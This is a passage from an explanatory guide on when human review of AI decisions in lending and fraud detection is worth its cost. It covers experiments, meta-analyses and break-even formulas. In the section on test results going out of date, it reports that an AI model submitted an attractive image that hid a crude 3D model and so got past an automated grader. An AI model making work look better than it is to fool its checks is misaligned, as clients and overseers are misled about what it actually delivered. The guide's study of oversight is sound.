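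The software was a simple matching rule, not a modern AI system, and the published figures do not show how many of the denials were wrong, but at least one was. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though only a test could have shown one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal such a denial.

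The second doctor's decision is perhaps more instructive than the 1.2 seconds, because that doctor considered van Terheyden's records and still repeated the software's mistake. More time for each claim would have helped only if the reviewers had also been willing to question the rule.

### What a checkpoint does well

Fixed checkpoints can still be useful, because people do catch failures that nobody predicted. An article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, though mostly critical of human oversight, cites child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. In the best-documented case, a technical fault gave call screeners in a US county the wrong risk scores for some families. The screeners followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval.

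Unlike the students in Zurich, the screeners had heard the caller and could look up the family's history, so a wrong score clashed with what they already knew. A loan officer who has spoken to the applicant is in a similar position, but one who sees only the AI's summary is closer to the students, and the lender should expect her to catch fewer errors.

In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) argued for using human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. This standard is sensible for known errors, but a lender cannot fully apply it to unknown ones. The lender could test its officers by planting several kinds of error they have not been told to expect. If the officers catch most of these, that is some evidence they would also notice a kind the lender has not imagined.

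A checkpoint can also slow the spread of an error. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent's unexpected actions may be hard to spot at the time and can compound as it keeps working in a bank's systems. Suppose an employer changes its pay slip layout and the AI starts misreading it at nine in the morning. A loan officer who spends five minutes on each file will have released at most 36 loans by noon, while an unattended system could have approved the whole queue. Her pace limits the damage even if she notices nothing, although it then only gives someone else more time to notice. This benefit disappears once she can approve 50 files in ten seconds. The argument for it rests more on arithmetic than on experiments, and a software limit on approvals per hour would slow the error just as well.

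Deterrence, which affects people but not the AI system, is harder to judge. An employee who wants to enter a false income so that the AI approves a friend's loan takes a bigger risk if an officer will open the file. The SERVSIG experiments support the general idea, since people were more careful when they expected somebody to check. However, BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. The findings are compatible if people change their behaviour only when there is a real chance that someone will look. The employee's colleagues will soon know whether the officer reads the files, and if she does not, the review will no longer deter them.

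A checkpoint's record can be valuable even when the review was poor. Cigna's monthly spreadsheets listed how many cases each medical director had handled, and van Terheyden's denial letter named the doctor who had signed it. Without those documents, reporters would have struggled to show how little review took place. But software could log the same approvals, so the officer's only unique contribution to the record is her reasons.

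Public trust may be the benefit with the most direct evidence. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's study chose between an algorithm's recommendations and another person's, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. When asked how far a human should always monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 to 100.

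The same people also felt more confident in predictions they could adjust, although those predictions were slightly worse. A lender could therefore gain its customers' trust with a review that does nothing for them. That trust depends on nobody finding out how long each review takes. The participants were also using the algorithm themselves, whereas an applicant whose loan depends on it might care more about whether she can get a wrong decision changed.

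### Blame without control

When a bad loan goes through a checkpoint, the officer's name is on it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people in this position often take the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish suggested that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator similarly bears the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

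One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but a control-room indicator had misled them about whether a crucial valve was closed. A loan officer with ninety seconds and an AI summary that leaves out the word "bonus" is in a similar but less serious position, since her employer chose the summary and the caseload.

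The usual reply is that an organisation can match accountability with authority. Darapaneni and colleagues make it a condition of assigning responsibility that the system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood and could influence it. An officer who had the pay slip, enough time and the power to refuse meets that condition and can fairly be held responsible for the loan. If she had none of these, the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the review. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly warns that adding a human should not be a way to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

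The reply is right in principle, but formal authority can hide a lack of control. Cigna's medical directors were senior doctors, and nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that the company forbade them to open a file. But every month they received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases. Their names appeared on the denial letters and later in the press, while patients had no way of knowing who had designed the system. Elish's argument only partly fits them, because a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds surely knows that she has not reviewed them.

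A lender that wants to be fair to its officers can also record with each approval how many files the officer had that day, which documents appeared on her screen, and who set the target. If the borrower with the bonus later defaults, an investigator can then see whether the officer overlooked the pay slip or never had time to open it.

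## Test whether a person, the AI or both together do the task best

A reviewer who catches many errors may still be the wrong choice for a task, because the AI system might make fewer mistakes without her, or she might do better without it. A lender can find out by comparing the results when people do the task alone, when the AI does it alone, and when people do it using the AI.

### Run the same task three ways

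Reading an applicant's income from her pay slips is a good task to start with, because each file has a right answer. The lender collects past applications that the AI was not trained on, and two experienced clerks agree on the correct figure for each. The AI reads every file. Clerks read a random half of the files without the AI and the other half with it, at their usual pace and on the screens they would use on the job. Every clerk reads some files each way, so the lender cannot mistake a difference between clerks for an effect of the AI. No clerk sees the same file twice, because she might remember it.

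The lender then sorts the errors by type, cost and the applicants they affect. In the invented results below, the lender assigns a cost of $400 to an income figure that is too high, because it can lead to a loan the applicant cannot afford, and $150 to one that is too low.

| Per 1,000 files | Clerk alone | AI alone | Clerk with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income too high | 18 | 20 | 9 |
| Income too low | 22 | 5 | 19 |
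| All errors | 40 | 25 | 28 |
| Cost of the errors | $10,500 | $8,750 | $6,450 |
| Errors among 200 applicants with several jobs | 12 | 15 | 10 |
| Errors among the other 800 | 28 | 10 | 18 |

The AI alone makes the fewest errors, but its errors cost more than those made by the clerk with AI. Most of the AI's errors involve applicants with several jobs, which the total alone wouldn't show. The last two rows also suggest letting the AI read the simple files alone and having a clerk help with the rest, but nobody tested this arrangement. Before adopting it, the lender has to work out whether the review is worth the cost of the clerk's time.

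The costs are partly a matter of opinion. An applicant who loses a loan because of a wrong figure might put the damage well above $150, and a higher value would favour the AI alone. The lender should also be careful with small differences. Chance could easily explain the difference between 25 and 28 errors in 1,000 files, but it is less likely to explain the difference between 20 and 9.

At four minutes a file, a clerk needs about 67 hours to read 1,000 files, so few lenders can test every task this thoroughly. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) examines how to spread a limited number of human-checked cases over many tasks. If a firm knew how difficult each task was, it would set the number of checks for each in proportion to √(importance × difficulty ÷ cost per check), where difficulty is the variation in people's answers that the AI's predictions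 do not explain. A task four times as difficult as another, with the same importance and cost per check, would get twice as many checks.

Firms rarely know the difficulty in advance, so Ye and colleagues' method estimates it as the checks come in. On a real survey with 68 questions, the method needed at most 4.5% fewer human answers than an even split to reach the same accuracy. A lender therefore probably loses little by starting with an even split, unless its tasks differ greatly in importance or cost.

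### Refused applicants never show whether they would have repaid

The test is harder for the lending decision itself, because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. If the AI would have approved someone whom an officer refused, there is no repayment record to score the AI against. Leaving those cases out doesn't solve this, because the officers' screening then inflates the AI's score.

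*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to partly avoid the problem. The lender randomly chooses which applications the officer sees with the AI's advice. Suppose officers handle 1,000 applications without the advice and approve 700, and 640 of those borrowers repay while 60 default. They handle another 1,000 with the advice and approve 720, and 670 of those borrowers repay while 50 default.

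Let G be the number of applicants in each group who would repay a loan. Nobody knows G, but it should be about the same in both groups because the lender formed them at random. The officers wrongly refused G − 640 applicants without the advice and G − 670 with it. G cancels when we subtract, so the advice prevented 30 wrong refusals. It also prevented 10 bad approvals, for a total of 40 fewer errors, although the lender still doesn't know how many errors the officers made in either group.

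This works only if the advice affects repayment through the approval decision alone. If officers who see the advice also lend smaller sums, repayment may improve because the loans are smaller. The lender therefore has to hold the loan terms constant or evaluate the terms and the approval decision together.

The same records can give a range for the number of defaults with the AI working alone. Suppose the AI would have approved 710 applicants in the first group. Officers approved 650 of them, and 40 of those defaulted. Nobody lent to the other 60, so the AI's approvals would have included between 40 and 100 defaults, compared with 60 among the officers' approvals. That range is too wide to show which did better. It would be narrower if the officers and the AI had disagreed about fewer applicants.

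Another method uses differences in officers' approval rates. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed it in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* for judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. A lender that assigns applications to officers roughly at random could also use it. Among applicants whom the AI would approve, one officer might approve 80%, another 90% and a third 97%. The lender plots each officer's default rate against her approval rate and extends the line to 100% to estimate the default rate if everyone in that group had received a loan. The estimate is more trustworthy when some officers already approve nearly everyone, because the line then extends only slightly beyond the data.

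The most direct remedy is to lend to some people the lender would normally refuse. It could lend $1,000 each to 50 randomly chosen applicants just below its approval cutoff and track whether they repay. If ten default, the lender loses up to $10,000 but learns how often such applicants repay, which its old files can't show. A default also hurts the borrower, so the lender should choose only from applicants whose records suggest they can afford the payments. Credit records might also show whether refused applicants repaid a similar loan elsewhere, although those who found another lender may differ from those who didn't.

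### Together, people and AI usually do worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest early summary of such tests. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as *Hedges' g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. If scores typically vary by ten points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of five points.

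People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A firm that cared only about what these experiments measured would on average have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments they describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People identified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%.

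The kind of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better party alone by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, it did better by 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. For a lender, approving a loan is a decision task and drafting a letter to the applicant is a creation task, so good results with the letters would not show that the combination works well for approvals.

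Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise in October 2026 for generative AI only, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. They found the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination trailed whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35.

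The second figure is less certain than the first. It comes from 54 experiments, and leaving out eight unusual ones reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each automated step. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind today's.

The new analysis found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to support much of a conclusion. The new result is encouraging but exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and the researchers tested many possible factors without correcting for the number of tests.

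The benefit of explanations is less certain. In the 2026 data, AI help improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI explained its answers. But the explanations may only have persuaded people to follow an AI that was better than they were. If so, the lender could get the same benefit by letting the AI decide.

### What lending experiments found

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison of human and software decisions in lending. Starting in 2013, a large US car-loan company randomly assigned each application to either a human underwriter or software that made the whole decision. About 2 million applications led to roughly 140,000 loans, mostly to people with poor credit.

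The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the human underwriters' loans, with a return of about 29.1% on the money invested compared with 26.4%. Their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower. Many of the loans were still running, so Jansen and colleagues estimated part of the profit, but the gap was similar among loans that had reached the end of their term. The company's data did not include rejected applications. However, the software and the underwriters funded similar numbers of loans, so the software's higher profit probably did not come just from refusing more people.

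Part of the extra profit came from borrowers, who paid interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on the software's loans. A lender that measures success by profit will count the higher rates as an advantage, but borrowers would not. The test can only show which arrangement is best by the standard the lender chose beforehand.

Jansen and colleagues mention that car dealers sometimes gave the underwriters private information that helped a borrower get credit. But the dealer wanted to sell the car, and the underwriter earned commission and had to outbid other lenders for the loan, so neither had much reason to look for facts that counted against the borrower. The company restricted risky loans above 125% of the car's value, and human underwriters approved an unusually large number just below that limit. Three years later, the default rate in that range was 8 percentage points lower for the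 software's loans than for the underwriters' loans.

In comments on the study, also titled *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) asks whether the software outperformed people because of better incentives or because it processed information better. The answer matters because a lender can change a commission plan without replacing anyone. Incentives probably explain much of the gap near the 125% limit. They less obviously explain the other main result, that people did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex ones.

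That result raises doubts about the common practice of sending hard cases to people. Jansen and colleagues define a complex loan as one whose outcome is hard to predict from the data, and an underwriter who reads the same data has no obvious advantage with such loans. An application can also be hard because an important fact is missing, which an officer may be able to get by telephone. The experiment did not include underwriters who used the software's advice, so it covers only two of the three arrangements.

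*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested whether people improve on a model when they have more freedom to depart from it. The lenders were 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later and used a platform whose model recommended a credit limit for each customer. In late 2018 the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering that limit, and told them to use it when they had information the model lacked.

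Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others. The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. Suppliers with the slider did no better with those that had accounts, perhaps because the model already had enough information.

These suppliers had better private information than the car-loan underwriters. They knew how often a customer ordered and what it expected to buy next, and they talked to its staff. A credit model would have trouble learning that one customer with weak finances had told its supplier it would eventually pay because the supplier had given it 45 days' credit from the start.

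But suppliers also used the slider for other purposes. Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, payments got worse in the group with the slider, but that group's orders also grew much more. Some suppliers may therefore have knowingly accepted late payment to win sales. A lender that judges its officers only by defaults could mistake a commercial choice like this for bad judgement.

The experiment was short. Suppliers without the slider still had some freedom to depart from the model, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board. Missing outcomes were less of a problem here because suppliers mostly changed how much credit a customer got and could still see whether the customer paid.

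A more recent paper, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), examined loans that a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. The lender's AI used over 20,000 variables to recommend a decision and terms. A loan officer then met online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee handling the application, and made the final decision.

On average, the officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, although they increased it in 52% of cases. Officers added more value when their notes mentioned details like the applicant's supply chain, family support, or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when they knew the borrower personally, were behind colleagues on approvals, or had little experience of the borrower's industry. They also did slightly worse in the half hour before dinner.

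The AI had advised against 61% of these loans, so the comparison depends on assumptions about what the company would otherwise have earned. The comparison also leaves out everyone the officers refused. The company had brought officers back because the AI was rejecting too many applicants after regulators capped interest rates, so it may have been willing to accept a small loss on each loan in order to grow.

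Together, the three studies suggest that what an officer knows beyond the AI's file matters more than how difficult a case looks, and that sales targets can undo the advantage this knowledge gives.

### Most overrides hurt, but a few people override well

An average over all officers can hide a few who are much better than the rest. Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a large US city who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant before trial. To be fair to both strict and lenient judges, they compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

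When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. Overall, the overrides raised the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The better judges had served about as long as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

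A lender could use the same approach to find officers whose overrides help, but it would need many overrides from each officer. If an officer is right in 12 of 20 overrides, she may just be lucky, since a coin toss would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. A coin toss would rarely do as well as 120 out of 200. The record is also incomplete, because the lender can see what happened when she approved someone the AI would have refused, but not what would have happened when she refused someone the AI would have approved.

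The judges in that city did worse than an algorithm, but this is not true of judges everywhere. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's advice on cash bail in only some cases. The judge went against the advice in about 25% of those cases, and seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate. But following the advice automatically would have been worse, largely because the algorithm recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble without bail. Because the two bail studies had opposite results, a lender cannot tell from them whether its own loan officers would do better or worse than an algorithm.

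The instructions officers receive may also change the result. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. A lender should therefore test officers under the same instructions they will get afterwards. If it tells them to be sceptical during a two-week test and then sets a target for fast approvals, the results will no longer apply.

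The lender may also need to test how customers respond, because accurate advice does them little good if they ignore it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from AI alone with advice involving a human adviser, and asked whether customers benefited.

### Why a test result expires

Even a careful test describes only one version of an AI system, so its result can quickly go out of date. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as product designs, floor plans and data analyses. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. The best result on this test has risen quickly since then.

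| Best published result | Share of projects passed |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the newest figure and gives 17.9% for the previous version. A firm that tested the previous version in the autumn and then accepted the update would be relying on results from a much weaker system. Some of the rise over the year came from better software around the models and larger computing budgets, so a firm's results can change even if the model's name stays the same.

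A grading method can also become unreliable when the AI it grades changes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that had been adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. It passed far too many projects by newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while human judges passed 6.3% of them. In one submission, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. A lender that uses one AI system to grade another should likewise have people regrade a sample whenever either system changes.

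Even when it is up to date, the index cannot replace a lender's own test. It excludes projects that require dealing with people, so it includes nothing like a hardship call. It measures only AI working alone, not a person using AI. It also counts every failed project the same, whether the fault was cosmetic or expensive, while a lender needs to know whether the AI's errors lead to bad loans or wrong refusals.

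The Center for AI Safety found that agents did not fail more often on projects that had taken professionals longer. A lender therefore cannot assume that the AI will complete a four-minute task because it completed a four-hour one.

The index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private so that AI companies cannot train on them. A lender can likewise withhold the correct answers to its test files from its vendor. It can then test the next version of the system on the same files in an afternoon. Testing the clerks again takes longer but is still necessary, because people may check less carefully once they have seen the new system get most files right.

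## Calculate when a human review is worth its cost

In the three-way test of reading pay slips, errors cost the least when the clerk worked with AI, but that comparison left out her wages. A lender can use a short formula that accounts for her time, her corrections and her own mistakes to see which files are worth reviewing.

### The gain from one review

Suppose the AI system recommends approving a loan, and the lender is deciding whether an officer should review the file before the money goes out. The lender needs six numbers to decide, and the values here are invented.

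| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the AI is wrong about this file | 6% |
| d | Catch rate, the share of AI errors the officer finds and corrects | 70% |
| L | Loss from an AI error that nobody corrects | $1,000 |
| f | Wrong-override rate, the share of correct AI outputs the officer makes incorrect | 1% |
| K | Loss from a wrong override | $1,000 |
| c | Cost of the review, here 15 minutes at $60 an hour | $15 |

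Without a review, the lender expects to lose p·L on the file. With a review, it still loses p·(1 − d)·L on average from errors the officer misses. It also loses (1 − p)·f·K from correct recommendations that she spoils, and it pays c whatever she finds. Subtracting the expected loss with a review from the expected loss without one gives

*net gain = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·K − c*

For this file, the officer's corrections are worth $42 on average, her wrong overrides cost $9.40 and her time costs $15, so the review gains $17.60.

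To find the error probability at which a review just pays for itself, set the gain to zero and collect the terms containing p. This gives p·(dL + fK) = c + fK, so

*break-even p = (c + fK) ÷ (dL + fK)*

With these numbers, the threshold is 25 ÷ 710, or about 3.5%. The lender should review a file if the AI is more likely than that to be wrong about it.

Even a free review has a break-even point. If c is zero, the formula gives 10 ÷ 710, or 1.4%. At error rates below that, the officer does more harm than good because there are few errors for her to catch and many correct recommendations she could wrongly change.

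L and K swap when the AI recommends refusing a loan, because a missed error now turns away a good applicant and a wrong override lends to someone who defaults. If the lender counts only its own lost profit from a wrong refusal, say $150, it should review a refusal only when the AI is at least 22% likely to be wrong. If it also counts $1,350 of harm to the applicant, the break-even point drops to 2.4%. Whose losses the lender counts can therefore matter more than how accurate the AI or the reviewer is.

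### Ten thousand loan decisions

A lender makes 10,000 loan decisions a year, and its AI system gives each one a confidence score. Past files show how often the AI was wrong at each level of confidence. All amounts are the same as in the first example. The last two columns show the gain from one review if officers catch 40% or 70% of the errors.

| Group | Files | AI error rate | AI errors | Gain at 40% | Gain at 70% |
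|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8,000 | 1% | 80 | −$20.90 | −$17.90 |
| Medium risk | 1,500 | 6% | 90 | −$0.40 | $17.60 |
| High risk | 500 | 26% | 130 | $81.60 | $159.60 |

The yearly cost of each policy follows from these figures.

| Policy | Uncorrected AI errors | Wrong overrides | Officers' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $300,000 | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Review everything, catching 40% | $180,000 | $97,000 | $150,000 | $427,000 |
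| Review everything, catching 70% | $90,000 | $97,000 | $150,000 | $337,000 |
| Review medium and high risk, catching 70% | $146,000 | $17,800 | $30,000 | $193,800 |

Reviewing everything costs more than reviewing nothing, even when officers catch 210 of the 300 errors. This is because in the low-risk group, the officers' time costs $120,000 but prevents only $56,000 of losses, and they cause $79,200 of new losses by changing correct recommendations.

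The catch rate may also depend on the review policy. Officers who review everything encounter an error in 3 of every 100 files, while those who review only the riskier groups encounter one in 11 of every 100. People notice rare errors less reliably, so with the same staff a lender might catch 40% of the errors in reviewed files under the fixed checkpoint and 70% under selective review. The difference between the policies would then be $233,200 a year. These catch rates are guesses, and the lender would have to measure both.

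The lender can use the same calculation to decide whether longer reviews are worthwhile. If another ten minutes on a file raised the catch rate by 20 percentage points, the extra corrections would be worth 0.2 × p × $1,000, or $52 for a high-risk file, $12 for a medium-risk one and $2 for a low-risk one. Ten minutes cost $10 at $60 an hour, so the lender should spend the extra time on high-risk files and might barely justify it for medium-risk ones.

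### Larger losses and useless scores

Now suppose an uncorrected error costs $20,000, as it might with a business loan, while a wrong override still costs $1,000. With a 70% catch rate, the break-even error probability falls to 0.18%, and every group is above it. A fixed checkpoint that reviews everything is now the cheapest option at $2,047,000, compared with $2,967,800 for reviewing the two riskier groups and $6,000,000 for reviewing nothing. Reviewing the low-risk group becomes worth its cost when L, the cost of an uncorrected error, passes about $3,560.

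Most lenders have small and large loans in the same queue, so a rule based on confidence alone will miss some of the files most worth reviewing. A $200,000 loan that the AI gets wrong once in a hundred times may deserve an officer's review more than a $500 loan that it gets wrong once in ten. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, measured fraud in public datasets by both number of transactions and amount of money. Among card payments that a model approved automatically, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the payments. Among blockchain transactions, its share of the money was only about a twenty-fifth of its share of the transactions. A bank that counts only errors could therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate its losses.

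Selecting files by confidence score also depends on the score predicting errors. Suppose the lender's score doesn't, and the AI is wrong in 3% of files in every group. There are still 300 errors, but the 2,000 "risky" files are now a random fifth of all files. With L back at $1,000 and a 70% catch rate, each review loses $3.70. Reviewing the 2,000 files brings the total cost to $307,400, which is worse than reviewing nothing. With L at $20,000, each review gains $395.30, so the lender should review every file, and reviewing only 2,000 forgoes over $3 million. The lender has no reason to select files by a meaningless score, but it can still select them by loan size.

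Real scores are usually only partly useful. In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) simulated fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, and made the fraud score progressively noisier. With the noisiest score, holding suspicious payments for human review led to losses equal to 84.5% of the money at stake, compared with 78.2% for doing nothing. These losses include the harm to customers whose genuine payments analysts refused. A rule that also automatically blocked the highest-scoring payments refused 423,000 genuine payments and cost nearly eight times the money at stake.

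That score was still better than chance. It would have ranked a random fraudulent payment above a random genuine one about 70% of the time. But fraud was so rare that genuine payments still filled much of the top of the list. So a vendor's claim that a score is "70% accurate" in this sense doesn't show that the score can choose files for review. The lender needs the actual error rate in each score group, as in the table of 10,000 decisions.

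### Learning to defer

Since 1970, computer scientists have studied software that makes this choice itself by declining to answer when its confidence falls below a set level. If declining costs 1.5% as much as an error, the program should answer only when it is at least 98.5% confident. The break-even formula gives the same result for an officer who catches every error and never wrongly overrides the AI, because it reduces to c ÷ L, or $15 ÷ $1,000. With the fallible officer in the example, the AI needs to be only 96.5% confident.

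*Learning to defer* takes the person's mistakes into account. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) considered a program that either decides a case or passes it to an expert. If all errors are equally bad and the expert's time is free, the program should pass a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right.

The formula for the gain from a review is consistent with this. An officer who reviews a file makes the right decision with probability p·d + (1 − p)·(1 − f).

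| Group | AI right | Officer right after review | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 99.0% | 98.7% | −0.3 |
| Medium risk | 94.0% | 97.3% | 3.3 |
| High risk | 74.0% | 91.5% | 17.5 |

Her time costs 1.5% of the loss from an error, so her review is worth its cost only if she is right at least 1.5 percentage points more often than the AI. She meets that threshold in the medium- and high-risk groups.

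Mozannar and Sontag's main contribution was a way to train such a program. The program treats "pass this to the expert" as one more possible answer, and learns from past cases that record both the correct answer and the expert's answer. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough program, this training leads to the best rule.

Training the two parts together lets the program specialise. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, cases fall into two groups, and the expert always gets the larger group right. A simple program fitted to both groups may do badly on both. If the expert handles the larger group, the program can be fitted to the smaller one and do well. Similarly, a lender whose officers are excellent with self-employed applicants could focus its AI on salaried applicants.

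Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), a fraud-detection team, disagreed with this approach in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* because a program trained this way is weakest on the cases it expects to pass on. If half the officers are ill, the program has to decide applications from the self-employed, which it has learned to neglect. The team trained the two parts separately, which gives up some specialisation but produces a program that can cope when people are absent. That seems the better choice for most lenders because their staffing changes from week to week.

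In learning to defer, the expert replaces the program and need not see its answer. An officer reviewing a recommendation, however, has already seen it and may be anchored to it. A lender therefore can't use officers' accuracy when deciding alone as their catch rate when reviewing.

### When there are too few reviewers

The break-even rule assumes that an officer is always available. Suppose the lender has time for only 1,000 reviews a year, although 2,000 files are worth reviewing. It should start with the 500 high-risk files, where each review gains $159.60, and then review 500 medium-risk files, where each review gains $17.60. The total cost is then $211,400, compared with $193,800 if it could review all 2,000. If some reviews take longer than others, it should rank files by the gain per minute of review.

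The cost of a review now includes the value of whatever else the officer could have done with that time. On a quiet morning, reviewing a medium-risk file costs $15 of her time. If there are high-risk files she will never reach, it also costs the $159.60 she could have gained by reviewing one of those instead. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes a similar point about language models that pass questions to busy experts, where the cost of deferring depends on the state of the system.

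Which officer gets which file also matters. Alves and colleagues built a system with three parts: a fraud model, a second model that estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about a given case, and a program that assigns a batch of cases at the lowest expected cost without exceeding anyone's capacity. The second model needs only one analyst's decision for each past case, which is what most firms have, while many earlier methods needed every analyst to judge every case.

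They tested it on alerts about bank account applications, dividing the alerts among the fraud model and nine simulated analysts. The costs below are for one of six scenarios, in which a missed fraud counts as 1 and the rejection of an honest applicant as 0.057.

| Who decides the alerts | Cost per 100 alerts |
|---|---|
| Nobody, and the bank rejects them all | 4.79 |
| The fraud model alone | 4.58 |
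| Model and analysts, with alerts shared at random | 4.0 |
| Model and analysts, with alerts matched to whoever is likeliest to be right | 3.4 |

Matching did not always help. When rejecting an honest applicant cost very little, the system's estimates of which analyst would be right were no better than chance, and in one of the two such scenarios, matching did no better than assigning cases at random. The analysts were computer programs whose mistakes followed a formula, and real people may be harder to predict. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) instead presents a method that learns what each reviewer is good at during the work and stays within each reviewer's capacity.

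Alves and colleagues also foresaw that the best analyst would get the hardest cases, so her error rate would rise and her annual appraisal might suffer. They suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases and comparing people on those.

Reviews become less useful when they have a deadline, because an alert that expires before an analyst decides has a catch rate of zero. In Brazil, a bank can hold a suspicious Pix payment for 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the payment goes through and is hard to get back. In 2025, the official recovery process returned only 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims.

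Zeimarani and colleagues compared two rules for choosing which payments to hold. A fixed rule held payments above a certain score and blocked those above a higher one. A queue-aware rule never blocked payments automatically and held fewer as the queue grew.

| Analysts | Rule | Alerts that expired | Victims' money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Fixed | 2% | 12% |
| Six | Queue-aware | 1% | 22% |
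| Three | Fixed | 77% | 32% |
| Three | Queue-aware | 12% | 31% |

With a full team, the fixed rule was clearly better, partly because it blocked the worst payments without using any analyst's time. With half the team, the difference between the rules was small and could be due to chance. A bank that sets its threshold in a well-staffed month and keeps it through the holidays may leave most alerts unreviewed.

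With the same total hours, matching the six analysts' shifts to the daily pattern of payments instead of spreading them evenly over the day cut the share of the fixed rule's alerts that expired from 52% to 2%. These results come from a simulation in which every bank uses the same rule, so the exact losses would differ at a real bank. But the staffing result depends little on the simulation's details, because alerts that arrive in the evening need an analyst on shift then.

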